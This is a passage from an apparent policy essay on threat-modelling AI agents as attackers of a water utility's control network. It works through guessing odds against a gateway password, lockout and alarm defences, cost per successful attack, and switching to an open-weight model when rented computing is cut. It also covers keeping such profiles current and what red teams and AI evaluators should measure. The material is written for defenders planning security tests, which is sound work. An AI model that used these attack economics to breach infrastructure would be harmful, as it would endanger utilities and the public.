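| Gateway password | 20 guesses | 3,000 guesses on a copy | Extended |
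| Flaws in the gateway's software | None | 300 one-hour tries on a copy | Added |
| Response at night | None | The whole attack on a Saturday night | Added |
| Loss of computing | None | Cut off the rented model halfway, then run the open-weight version | Added |
| Running the pumps by hand | One drill | One drill | Unchanged, because it does not matter who disabled the controls |

Suppose the gateway password is on a list of 3,000 passwords, each equally likely to be correct. The criminals' 20 guesses would find it 0.7% of the time, so a short test would probably make the gateway look safe. Agents that can try the whole list would be certain to find it.

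The utility might respond by locking the gateway for 15 minutes after every ten wrong guesses. This limits the agents to about 400 guesses in ten hours, which gives them a 13% chance of success. But if one instance continues until the staff return at 8 a.m. on Monday, it can make about 1,440 guesses and has a 48% chance. If 50 wrong guesses also trigger a call to an engineer who disconnects the gateway within half an hour, the agents get only about 70 guesses and a 2% chance. Requiring staff to plug in a physical security key to log in would make guessing the password useless.

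The software test is harder to interpret. Even if all 300 tries fail, an attacker who spent all 400 hours on the gateway could still have a 98% chance of getting in. Showing that the chance is below 5% would cost the utility more than $400,000 in computing.

The utility would do better to replace the gateway with a data diode, which lets data out of the control network but lets nothing in. Managers could still see the readings, though they could no longer control the pumps from the office. The testers could then look for other connections between the two networks.

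The utility drops the USB test only from its plan for the AI attacker. If it still expects attacks by ordinary criminals, it should keep the test in its wider programme.

### Objections to dropping the persona

People still choose most targets. Of the four attacks investigated in most detail, agents chose the target only in the one on Hugging Face. A persona of the person in charge can help the utility judge whether it is a likely target, whether the attacker would negotiate and whether the threat of arrest would deter them. The persona is less useful for predicting what happens once the agents are inside. In Monterrey, a persona based on the intruder's earlier interests would have led testers to ignore the gateway. The threat model can therefore include a few lines about the person alongside the agents' profile. The IAEA advises caution about excluding a highly capable adversary merely because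 it seems to have no motive.

Capabilities-based planning starts from what an opponent could do, and critics complained that it gave planners no priorities. An AI attacker without limits would create the same problem, but the utility's attacker has a budget. The utility can estimate the attacker's average cost per success by dividing the cost of a try by its chance of working. A route that works 1% of the time at $18 a try costs $1,800 per success, so a budget of $7,200 is ample. If the route works only 0.01% of the time, each success costs $180,000, and the same budget gives the attacker a 4% chance. The utility should start with the cheap routes that could cause the most harm.

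Setting the budget is still a matter of judgement, because there is always an attacker with a larger one. In nuclear security, a designated authority makes this judgement and records why it excluded an adversary, though it normally keeps the record confidential. When the threat model uses a persona such as Colin, the same decision can depend on how patient a tester imagines him to be.

A more practical objection is that most intruders exploit basic faults, which existing methods already find. Evidence from two cases supports this. Dragos reports that the Monterrey intruder used familiar weaknesses and publicly known techniques, and TrendAI reached a similar conclusion about the attacks in Japan. A utility whose gateway still has the manufacturer's password should change it before anyone writes a profile. Small utilities also have little time to spare. In Just Security, the institute's researchers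 warn against giving such organisations unsuitable tools, and note that the open-source project cURL stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of poor AI-generated reports.

But existing methods find basic faults only where testers look. If one of the utility's 240 accounts has an old password, a test of 50 accounts will miss it 79% of the time. An AI attacker can check them all, so the main benefit of the new profile may be a more thorough search for ordinary mistakes. The profile can also be short, and the utility's has eight rows.

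Finally, calling an AI system a "threat actor" may suggest that it has intentions like a person's. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own work and mention critics who compare such language in AI safety research to 1970s claims that apes had learned human language. They keep the term because it gives analysts a shared vocabulary, and say they make no claim about what the system intends.

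A profile can mostly avoid theorizing about what the agents want, because the number of instances, the budget and the success rate at each task describe what they can do. The utility's profile also lists the agents' task, the instruction they received. This is worth keeping because it can help predict a target, as the test at OpenAI pointed towards Hugging Face.

### Keeping a profile current

A profile of an AI attacker can become outdated within months. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated when AI might manage hacking tasks that take an expert a month. To reach that point, the length of tasks AI can manage would have to double about seven times from AISI's mid-2025 figures. That would happen in 2030 at AISI's earlier estimate of one doubling every eight months, or in spring 2028 at the newer estimate of 4.7 months.

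News of attacks also arrives late. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, described the Monterrey intrusion in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) on 7 May, the day after Dragos reported it and about four months after it happened. At AISI's newer rate, the length of task that models can manage would have grown by about 80% in that time.

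The IAEA recommends reviewing a design basis threat on a regular schedule, when the threat changes and after an incident that offers lessons. If a new threat cannot wait for the revision, the authorities and operators deal with it separately in the meantime. The utility could adapt this as follows:

- **Every three months:** update the price of computing, the models available and their strong and weak skills.
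- **Every year:** review the budget, the access assumed and the division of responsibility between the utility and the government.
- **At once:** review the profile if a new model completes a test that earlier models failed, if an open-weight model catches up with the one in the profile, if investigators publish a relevant attack, or if the utility installs an agent or connects a new system.

Each version of the profile should have a date, an owner and a source for every number, with guesses marked as guesses. When the profile changes, the testers should run the old and new versions once against the same defences. Otherwise, if the agents get further than they did the year before, nobody will know whether the attacker has improved or the defences have weakened.

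Few small utilities could do all this themselves. A body such as WaterISAC could maintain the rows on models, prices and skills for the whole sector, leaving each utility to add its own systems and access.

### What each field needs to measure

Most of the numbers in such a profile are still guesses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which treats AI-assisted attacks as a game between attacker and defender, calls the attacker's capability the most important and least settled input. It uses illustrative values for now and suggests replacing them with values from AI evaluations. Gekker and colleagues found related demand among security leaders and experts, who gave fifth place for cost-effectiveness to threat models of AI systems that attack their host computers.

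Different fields would have to supply different measurements:

| Field | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Cyber red teaming | Tries and cost per success at each step, starting from the last foothold; time until someone acts on an alarm |
| Incident investigation | Number of instances, the model and scaffold, failed actions, and who chose the target |
| AI evaluation | Success rates for separate skills at several budgets, with and without safeguards and active defenders |
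| Wargaming | Time that real managers take to decide; how often agents on a cyber range make moves that human players did not predict |
| Infrastructure protection | How long a site can run by hand, and the harm from each further hour without its controls |

Investigators often have the logs already, so they could report an attacker's failed actions as well as the successful ones with little extra work. Red teams could then estimate the chance of success per attempt. At present, they mostly have to take that figure from cyber ranges, where the network may be undefended.

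In Just Security, the institute's researchers call for tests based on realistic attacks with several stages, kept private or shared only with cleared people. Developers who train models to do well on the tests could speed up the development of the abilities being measured. But a water utility needs to see the results to plan. A government institute could keep the tests secret and publish only the figures a profile needs, such as the cost of each success and the skills at which the agents failed.
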